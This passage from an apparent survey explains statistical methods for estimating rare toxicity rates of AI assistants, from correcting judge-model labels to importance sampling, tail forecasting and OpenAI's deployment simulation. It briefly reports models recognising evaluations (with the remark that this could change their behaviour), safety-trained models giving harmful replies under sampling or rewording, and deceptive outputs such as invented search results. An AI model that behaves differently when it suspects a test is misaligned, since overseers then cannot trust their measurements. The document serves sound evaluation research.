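1. Run the estimator on a large number *N* of replies and calculate the share it flags.
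2. Run it on the *n* replies that people have labelled, and calculate the average of the human label minus the estimator's label, counting toxic as 1 and harmless as 0.
3. Add the second number to the first.

Writing *f* for the estimator's label and *Y* for the human one, the result is

$$\hat T = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i}_{\text{large set}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-f_j)}_{\text{human-labelled sample}}.$$

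Suppose the estimator flags 1.445% of 100,000 replies. In a separate random sample of 2,000, people find 10 toxic replies. The estimator flags 9 of those and 20 harmless ones, 29 in all. In this sample, it therefore overstates the toxicity rate by (29 − 10)/2,000 = 0.95 percentage points. Subtracting this from 1.445% gives an estimated toxicity rate of 0.495%.

The method is unbiased however bad the estimator is, because the second step measures the bias and the third removes it. The 95% interval is

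$$\hat T \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where the first variance is that of the difference between the two labels and the second is that of the estimator's label. Since *N* is large, the first term dominates. With human labels alone, the formula would contain only the variance of *Y*, divided by *n*. Prediction-powered inference therefore beats human labels alone when the difference between the labels varies less than the human label itself. For a rare property, this means roughly that the estimator must make errors less often than the assistant is toxic.

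The estimator in the example fails this test. It is wrong on 1.045% of replies, while only 0.5% are toxic. The margin is 0.45 points, compared with 0.31 for the 2,000 human labels alone, so the deployer would do better to ignore the estimator. If the estimator's specificity were 99.9%, it would be wrong on only 0.15% of replies and the margin would shrink to 0.18 points.

A refinement called PPI++ prevents a poor estimator from making the result worse. It starts from the human average and adds only part of the correction:

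$$\hat T_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}Y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}f_j\right).$$

The bracket compares the flag rate in the large set with that in the labelled sample. If the rate is higher in the sample, the sample may contain too many toxic replies by chance, in which case the estimate should come down. It may also contain too many false alarms, in which case lowering the estimate is a mistake. The weight λ balances these possibilities. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the estimator out. For the estimator in the example, the best weight is about 0.30.

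*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this method to comparisons of translation systems. With the best weight, the variance is never higher than with human labels alone. When the large set is much bigger than the labelled one, the share of human labels that an estimator saves is about the square of its correlation with the human labels. For the assistant, that share is 28% if the estimator's specificity is 99% and 74% if it is 99.9%. In practice, the deployer has to estimate the best weight from the labelled sample, and ten toxic replies give only a rough estimate. Gao and colleagues also warn that the usual intervals can fail in small samples.

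### Which method gives narrower intervals

Two recent papers compare these methods for judge models and disagree about which to recommend. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper first released in November 2025, recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction with an interval that accounts for all three sources of uncertainty. Its basic variance is

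$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{N}+(1-T)^2\,\frac{\text{specificity}\,(1-\text{specificity})}{m_0}+T^2\,\frac{\text{sensitivity}\,(1-\text{sensitivity})}{m_1}\right],$$

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of harmless and toxic replies in the human-labelled sample. Before using the formula, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and make a similar adjustment to the flag rate. An estimator that caught ten toxic replies out of ten then gets a sensitivity of 11/12, or 92%, which avoids treating it as perfect on so little evidence.

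They tested this in simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. They did 10,000 runs per setting, each with 1,000 items labelled only by the judge and 200 also labelled by people. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel.

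They then used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two classes. A small pilot sample gives rough error rates, and a formula uses them to allocate the remaining labels. For the assistant, their shortcut gives a ratio of 22 harmless replies for each toxic one, but under the formula above, the variance is lowest at about 66 to one. The shortcut uses the raw flag rate, which here is nearly three times the true rate.

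*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, PPI++ and two other methods. One is maximum likelihood, which finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that together best fit all the data. The other comes from statistical theory about the lowest possible variance. For yes-or-no labels, it calculates the share of toxic replies separately for the flagged and unflagged parts of the labelled sample, then averages the two shares, weighted by how common each group is overall. This is the same arithmetic as in the plan with separate groups, applied to a single random sample.

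In large samples, this method is provably as precise as maximum likelihood and as PPI++ with the best weight. Ordinary prediction-powered inference is less precise, and the Rogan-Gladen correction is the least precise unless the judge is perfect.

The simulations used 2,000 items with true rates from 10% to 90%, and judges whose sensitivity and specificity were 60%, 70% or 80%. People labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the items. The 90% intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true rate about 90% of the time, though the Rogan-Gladen intervals were often wider than necessary. PPI++ and the efficient method gave the narrowest intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the narrowest ones.

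The methods ranked in the same order on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. With human labels for 10% of the votes (fewer than 50 per pair of models), the three best methods' intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide. Intervals from ordinary prediction-powered inference averaged 35 to 44 points, and those from Rogan-Gladen averaged 76 to 96, nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%.

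Apart from zero, the lowest true rate in either paper's main simulations was 5%, ten times the assistant's rate. The table applies the papers' variance formulas to the assistant, assuming 2,000 human labels from a random sample, 100,000 automatic labels and a sensitivity of 90%. The figures are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Method | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
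| Human labels alone | ±0.31 | ±0.31 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±0.51 | ±0.19 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.45 | ±0.18 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±0.26 | ±0.16 |

The three corrected methods rank in the same order as in Chen and colleagues' results, but the quality of the estimator matters more than the choice of method. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared their correction with human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to do better, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. With a toxicity rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 90%, a judge would need a specificity above about 99.6% for the correction to beat human labels alone.

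Symmetric margins are also misleading near zero. Chen and colleagues build their intervals on the log-odds scale, which keeps both ends between 0% and 100%. For the assistant, this turns the PPI++ interval of 0.5% plus or minus 0.26 points into one from 0.29% to 0.85%.

### How many human labels an estimator can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on all methods of this kind. They consider any unbiased method that combines a random sample of human labels with any number of automatic ones. If ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of label, the automatic labels can make the human sample worth at most

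$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times its actual size. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the model under test succeeds at its task (and at least half the time). An automatic judge can then at best double the value of the human labels, or halve the number that the deployer needs.

For toxicity, a reply counts as a success if it is harmless, and 99.5% of the assistant's replies are. The estimator with a specificity of 99% agrees with the raters on 98.96% of replies, which is below 99.5%, so the limit applies and each human label is worth only 1.4 labels used without the estimator. With a specificity of 99.9%, agreement rises to 99.85%, the limit no longer applies, and each label is worth 3.8. However, a safer assistant needs a better estimator to save the same amount of labeling. If the assistant's toxicity rate fell to 0.05%, the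 limit would apply again even at 99.9% specificity, and each label's value would drop back to 1.4.

High agreement with the ground truth also does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that at any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, the judge's labels can be worthless for this purpose. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the judge reduced the number needed by less than a factor of two, and often by far less, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

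The proof assumes that people label replies at random, and Dorner and colleagues mention other sampling plans as a possible way around it. The choice of plan makes a large difference when toxicity is rare. Labeling 1,445 flagged replies and 2,000 unflagged ones gives about the same variance as labeling 17,000 random replies, which takes nearly five times as many labels. The first plan needs fewer labels because it uses the estimator to decide which replies people should read.

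### When the error rates change

All these methods assume that what the deployer learned from the human-labelled sample also holds for the replies being measured. The Rogan-Gladen correction requires the classifier's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both. Prediction-powered inference requires the average difference between human and automatic labels to be the same, and that difference depends on how common toxicity is as well as on sensitivity and specificity. PPI++ uses the labelled sample's toxicity rate directly.

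Suppose the deployer measures everything correctly, then updates the assistant and reuses the old human labels. The table shows what each method would report on average after each of three changes.

| Change after the update | True rate | Flag rate | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 1.45% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Specificity falls to 98.5% | 0.50% | 1.94% | 1.06% | 1.00% | 0.65% |
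| Specificity rises to 99.5% | 0.50% | 0.95% | −0.06% | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Toxicity rises to 2.1% | 2.10% | 2.87% | 2.10% | 1.92% | 0.93% |

If specificity falls by half a percentage point, perhaps because the estimator more often misclassifies the new version's writing style as toxic, the Rogan-Gladen corrected toxicity rate doubles. If specificity rises by the same amount, the corrected rate falls to about zero. The assistant's true toxicity rate is unchanged in both cases. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the corrected rate but would not remove the error.

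The last row shows the reverse problem, where the error rates stay the same but half the prompts are now hostile. The Rogan-Gladen correction finds the new rate exactly, while PPI++, the most precise method in the earlier comparison, underestimates it by more than half. Lee and colleagues' main argument for the Rogan-Gladen correction is that, in their simulations, it alone remained unbiased when the true rate differed between the labelled sample and the test data.

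The assumption that error rates are constant is doubtful for toxicity, although it has been described as mild. Harmless replies to hostile prompts are often harder to judge, and in earlier experiments a classifier's errors changed with the text's style, its language and the model that wrote it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the assumption can fail. Two judge models graded answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated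 its lead at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, and weakening the claim if the values are low or clearly different. However, similar values do not guarantee that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance and the models were almost equally accurate, yet correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

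If the deployer knows what makes the error rates vary, such as language or reply length, they can correct the measured rate for each group separately and combine the results. Lee and colleagues suggest this, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of it in a maximum likelihood method. Each group then needs its own human labels, and the error rates become even less certain in small groups.

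The more reliable remedy is to take the human-labelled sample from the same replies the deployer wants to measure. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest, where the labels that check the judge come from the same sampling scheme as the measurement. The assistant would therefore need new human labels for every new version and whenever the mix of prompts changes noticeably.

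## Estimating rates too low for ordinary sampling

The corrections so far rely on raters finding some toxic replies. If the imaginary assistant improved until only 1 reply in 100,000 was toxic, a random sample of 2,000 replies would contain no toxic ones 98% of the time. Rates of this order are realistic, as OpenAI's harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Measuring them requires either a very large sample or a different sampling method.

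### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose raters read 10,000 random replies and find nothing toxic. The true rate *T* could still be above zero, because a sample of *n* replies is clean with probability (1 − *T*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-T)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

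If a test of n randomly sampled replies finds no toxic ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the toxicity rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 replies the limit is 0.03%, so an assistant that wrote no toxic replies in the test could still write 300 a day if it answers a million prompts a day.

Even a rate of one harmful reply in a million is not negligible at high volume. As Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a model with that rate would produce one harmful reply a day on average if it received a million queries a day. About 37% of days would have none, but a whole week without one would be very unusual. To rule out a rate above one in a million, raters would need to check three million replies and find none harmful.

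Measuring the rate takes far more. The relative standard error of a simple count, meaning its typical error as a share of the true rate, is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}},$$

where *nT* is the expected number of toxic replies in the sample. An error of 10% requires about 100 toxic replies, and at one in a million that means generating and judging 100 million.

Adding up the probabilities of all toxic replies avoids sampling but is possible only for very short texts. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) did this for a small model with one prompt, two-token outputs and a list of bad words. It took about 50,000 evaluations of the model, and each further token would multiply that number by roughly 50,000. The paper is mainly about training, where rarity causes a similar problem. Standard reinforcement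 learning directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model generates it, so progress in the paper's experiment slowed as bad replies became rare.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws replies from a substitute that writes toxic text more often than the real model does, and then corrects for the difference. The substitute is usually a modified copy of the model. For a single prompt *c*, the method has four steps:

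1. Have the substitute write *n* replies to the prompt.
2. Run the estimator on each reply to decide whether it is toxic.
3. Give each toxic reply a weight, which is its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the substitute.
4. Add up the weights of the toxic replies and divide by *n*.

If *p* is the real model and *q* the substitute, the estimate is

$$\hat P(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i\mid c)}{q(y_i\mid c)}\,h(c,y_i), \qquad y_i\sim q(\cdot\mid c).$$

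The real model writes a given toxic reply with probability *p*, and the substitute writes it with probability *q*. Each time the reply appears in the substitute's samples, it counts as *p*/*q*, so its average contribution per sample is *p*, the same as in ordinary sampling. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided the substitute can write every toxic reply that the real model could write.

Suppose the three tokens of an insult have probabilities of 0.004, 0.05 and 0.05 under the real model, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.05 under the substitute. The whole insult then has a probability of 0.00001 under the real model and 0.01 under the substitute. Its weight is the ratio of the two, 0.001, so each time the substitute produces the insult, it counts as a thousandth of a toxic reply.

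The weights are calculated from the model's next-token probabilities. These don't have to be calibrated, because the weights depend on how likely the model is to write a reply, not how likely a person is to. But the probabilities must match the product's settings, so if the software chooses only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step, *p* must be calculated with the same restriction. Whether a reply counts as toxic still depends on the estimator.

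The gain can be very large. If a prompt draws a toxic reply 1 time in 10,000, ordinary sampling with a budget of 500 replies has a relative error of 1/√0.05, or about 450%. It finds no toxic replies 95% of the time, and when it does find one, the estimate is at least 20 times too high. If a substitute is toxic 10% of the time and makes every toxic reply exactly 1,000 times as likely, about 50 of the 500 replies are toxic. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 replies to match that error.

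### Unequal weights

A real substitute does not make every toxic reply more likely by the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. In terms of the relative error, their formula is

$$(\text{relative error})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{V}{r}\right],$$

where *r* is the share of the substitute's replies that are toxic, and *V* is the variance of the toxic replies' weights divided by the square of their mean. If all the weights are equal, *V* is 0, and the formula gives the 13% in the example.

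Suppose instead that half of the real model's toxic replies are open insults and half are veiled contempt. The substitute is still toxic 10% of the time, but it writes open insults in 9.9% of its replies and veiled contempt in only 0.1%. An open insult now has a weight of about 0.0005, and a reply with veiled contempt has a weight of 0.05, a hundred times higher. *V* is about 24, and the relative error rises from 13% to 71%.

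This often can't be seen from the samples. In 61% of runs, the 500 replies contain no veiled contempt. The toxic replies then all have the same weight, the margin of error looks small, and the estimate is about half the true rate. Yang and colleagues warn about this problem. The replies that a substitute produces too rarely have the largest weights and are also the least likely to appear in a sample, so a very bad substitute can produce more reassuring weights than a better one.

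Equal weights are harder to achieve for long replies because a reply's weight is the product of the two models' probability ratios at each token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 100-token reply changes by a factor of 131.

Yang and colleagues tested their own method on more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For the rarest of these, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the work of preparing the substitute. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor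 of about 16 of the true probability. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a competing method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found no instances of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Harmful replies from models that usually refuse

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to safety-trained models. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without jailbreaks. A fine-tuned judge model scored the replies. The researchers first compared a single greedy reply to each request, generated by always picking the most likely token, with 10,000 ordinary random replies. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

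| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column is a worst-case figure that grows with the number of samples, like toxicity probability over 25 continuations, so Llama 3.1 8B's 74% does not mean that it is harmful 74% of the time. The figure is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, this column would show about 63% even for a model that always refused. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge was much more accurate than that on plain refusals, but it may have made more mistakes on replies that partly complied.

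The researchers then used a substitute's output to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each request. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction was similar for sycophancy and made-up facts, which the researchers tested with innocent but leading questions. The advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

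The agreement is good evidence for probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 and above. Below that, the comparison becomes unreliable because harmful replies are too rare in the samples. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 samples contain only one on average. Some published estimates are far smaller, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Ordinary sampling could never check such a figure, which could equally be low because the substitute missed the way the model usually produces harmful replies.

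Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. Ordinary rewording changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 10 million to 28% with the most harmful wording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but ordinary sampling confirmed that they were real. In 100 replies per prompt, the model wrote something harmful for 11% of 100 original requests and 61% of their worst rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model treats the question in general.

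Angell and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. It requires access to the model's weights, so the model's developer can use it but a company that rents the model through an online interface cannot. Every estimate also depends on a fallible judge. The researchers tested the method on small, fixed sets of questions, in single-turn conversations, with models that do not reason before answering. They could not check it on most everyday prompts because the chance of a bad reply is too small.

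### Reallocating samples within the real model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, adapted from physics simulations, that uses the real model rather than a substitute. It generates many replies in parallel, pauses at intervals, and devotes more computation to the replies that seem to be turning toxic.

Suppose 100 half-written replies each have a weight of 0.01, and 2 of them look hostile. The software puts those 2 in one group and the other 98 in another, then draws 50 replies from each group, copying some and dropping others. The harmless group keeps its total weight of 0.98, so each of its 50 replies now has a weight of 0.0196. The hostile group keeps its total of 0.02, so each of its 50 replies has a weight of 0.0004. The model then continues writing all 100 replies, and the estimate is the total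 weight of those that end up toxic. Because each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups, though bad groups make it less precise.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a tiny model trained on children's stories. In just over a million ordinary samples, the model's continuation of one story opening was toxic about 1.24 times in 100,000, which served as the reference rate. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the new method had a typical error of about 160%, compared with about 240% for ordinary sampling, so each of its samples was worth about two ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary sampling here, with an error of 300% by the same calculation. Their tenfold savings on larger models may well be real, but they depend on having a good substitute for the task. Liu and colleagues also report how far each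 method's average was from the reference rate, with differences as small as 1%. These differences mean little because the reference rate is based on about 13 toxic stories and could easily be off by 28%.

For more common behaviour, the two methods may not be worth the extra effort. On hate and harassment requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the reference rate was 3.8%. With 1,024 samples, Angell and colleagues' method gave 2.1% on average, and the new method gave 3.2%. Counting the harmful replies among 1,024 ordinary samples would have a typical error of only about 16% of the reference rate.

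The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of toxicity changes. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, and then reused the old samples. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low, because its substitute concentrated on severe cases and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. The best versions of the new method were within about 2%. A deployer who revises the labelling guidelines would need a new substitute and new samples, but could relabel existing replies from the real model.

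### From tested prompts to the worst prompt in deployment

These methods estimate the risk for one prompt at a time, but the assistant's toxicity rate is an average over all prompts. Some of the risk may come from prompts too rare to appear in the test set.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used a deliberately simple setting. They fed random strings of tokens to models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They used about 4 billion random inputs to establish the true rates, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

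One approach uses importance sampling over prompts instead of replies. The other, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. It doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the output. The better of its two versions splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different prompts. If the parts are independent, 65,536 recordings yield about 4 billion artificial ones.

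Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because searching for examples is sometimes hopeless. For example, if a program scrambles its input like a cryptographic hash, it is infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, but easy to estimate that output's probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops another method for the same setting.

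Wu and Hilton estimated the probability of single tokens, which is far from measuring toxicity because toxicity rarely depends on one token. Importance sampling over prompts also requires knowing how probable each prompt is in real use. Wu and Hilton knew these probabilities because they designed the prompt distribution, but a deployer has only a sample of users' prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, need only such a sample. They estimate the probability of a bad reply for each test prompt and use the highest values to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. If *P* is a prompt's probability of a bad reply, they convert it to a score and assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the score rises in a straight line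 with the logarithm of the number of prompts:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln P), \qquad \ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b.$$

Here ψ is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend the line.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a risk above 10<sup>−4</sup> and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10<sup>−3</sup>. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. Under the formula, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27. The worst prompt in 10,000 would have a risk of about 0.6%, the worst in 100,000 about 2%, and the worst in a million about 5%.

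Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest few.

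Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model, rather than the probability of any harmful reply. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled replies and searched them for keywords, and the forecasts were still accurate. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates in place of the single-sentence probabilities. However, the ten highest values vary by chance between test sets, and the forecasts never went beyond a thousand times the size of the test set. The forecasts also depend on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is doubtful if attackers adapt to the model.

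Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast with their reworded requests. If a share *s* of the tested prompts exceeds a risk threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts will exceed it is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For example, a share of 0.1% gives a 63% chance for 1,000 new prompts. Forecasts from 30% of the rewordings matched the other 70% well, but a random split leaves versions of the same question on both sides, which makes the task easier than predicting new questions. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any *n* if no tested prompt exceeds the threshold, while the extreme value method can still make a forecast.

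### Upper limits with a guarantee

A deployer may only need to know that the rate is below some limit. The rule of three is one way to guarantee this, and *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to other measures of harm. A prompt here is the standing instruction that a company adds to every user's message. The method takes several candidate prompts and keeps those for which it can guarantee, with a chosen probability, that a measure of harm stays below a chosen limit.

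In Zollo and colleagues' main example, a company wants to be 95% sure that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's replies have a toxicity score no higher than 0.05. They tried 20 instructions on 3,500 user queries and scored the replies with an automatic classifier. The instruction that produced the most helpful replies broke the limit on new queries, but the most helpful of the instructions that passed the test stayed within it.

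For a single instruction, a simple version of the test counts the replies that score above 0.05. If the true share were 7.5%, about 262 of the 3,500 replies would score above that on average, and the chance of 236 or fewer would be only 5%. A count of 236 or fewer is therefore enough for the guarantee. Testing many instructions requires a stricter standard, since one might pass by luck. With 20 candidates, one simple approach is to allow each a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%, which changes the rule of three to a rule of six.

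The choice of formula strongly affects the upper limit when rates are low. After 10,000 clean replies, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for bounding an average, gives an upper limit of 1.2%, which is 40 times the limit from the rule of three. Zollo and colleagues found Hoeffding's inequality looser than a more specialised bound in an experiment on computer code.

The company's guarantee does not cover the other 7.5% of replies. For the assistant, that could be 75,000 replies a day, and they could be as abusive as the model can produce. The guarantee also applies to the classifier's score, not to people's judgments of toxicity. Most importantly, it assumes that the test queries are an independent random sample of those the chatbot will receive. If the users or their habits change, the 95% no longer holds.

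Zollo and colleagues offer a partial remedy for a company that has unlabelled examples of the new queries. Their method estimates how much more or less common each old query is among the new ones, randomly keeps old queries with probability proportional to that ratio, and adds a margin for errors in the ratio. In a test, they moved from ordinary queries to deliberately hostile ones. The uncorrected limit on the median toxicity score was 0.00078, but the actual median was 0.00083, so the guarantee failed. The corrected limit of 0.01541 held, but it was almost 19 times higher than the actual median. The remedy also assumes that the same query would still get the same score, and it can't cover attacks that no one has tried yet, because it needs examples of them.

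### False alarms at very low rates

All these methods rely on the estimator's labels being correct, and false alarms distort the measured rate more as toxicity becomes rarer. If the assistant's true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the estimator wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, the measured rate will be about 100 times the true rate, however many samples the deployer draws.

The correction for ordinary rates does not help here. Raters would have to label about 10 million harmless replies to bring the standard error of the false-alarm rate down to 1 in 100,000, and that error would still be as large as the rate the deployer wants to measure.

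Importance sampling has the same problem, because it estimates how often the real model's replies would be flagged, including false alarms. It also makes each false alarm more conspicuous. In the earlier example, with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a toxic reply has a weight of 0.001 and a harmless one a weight of about 1.1. One harmless reply labeled toxic therefore adds 0.22 percentage points to the estimate, 22 times the true rate. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 36% of runs would include at least one such error. But people can read all 500 replies, and they should read a flagged reply several times if its weight is large.

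## Forecasting the rate before release and checking it afterwards

Before releasing a new version of an assistant, a deployer wants to know its toxicity rate on prompts that nobody has sent yet. Estimators and corrections work on existing replies, but a forecast also needs an assumption about what users will ask. A poor assumption can add more error to the forecast than a poor estimator.

### How the mix of prompts moves the rate

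The overall toxicity rate can change while the model stays the same. If a model gives toxic replies to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 5% of provocative ones, its overall rate is 0.49% when 8% of prompts are provocative and 0.88% when 16% are. The rate would also reach 0.88% if the share of provocative prompts stayed at 8% but the model gave toxic replies to 9.9% of them, about twice as many as before. The overall rate alone does not show which of the two happened.

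A changing mix of prompts can also hide an improvement. Suppose a new version halves the toxicity rate on provocative prompts to 2.5%. With the old mix of prompts, its overall rate would be 0.29%. But if the release attracts people who want to test its limits, and provocative prompts rise to 16% of the total, the overall rate will be 0.48%, almost the same as before. A forecast of 0.29% would be too low even if it used the correct toxicity rate for each type of prompt.

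### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's answer is to assume that next month's prompts will resemble last month's. It calls the method deployment simulation, and its researchers tested it on the company's own releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
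2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, label the replies with a judge model, and take the flagged share as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real replies from the new model and compare.

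The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so any earlier assistant replies still come from the old model. If the new model would have calmed an angry user three messages earlier, the simulation does not capture that. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but saw no meaningful improvement.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, and recognising one could change its behaviour. The researchers had GPT-5.2 guess whether conversations came from an evaluation. According to OpenAI, it classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, but nearly all conversations from traditional tests. Newer models may suspect a test more often. When OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra on its employees' coding tasks, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of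 cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison is rough because several models had produced the original traffic.

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, including harassment and hate, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

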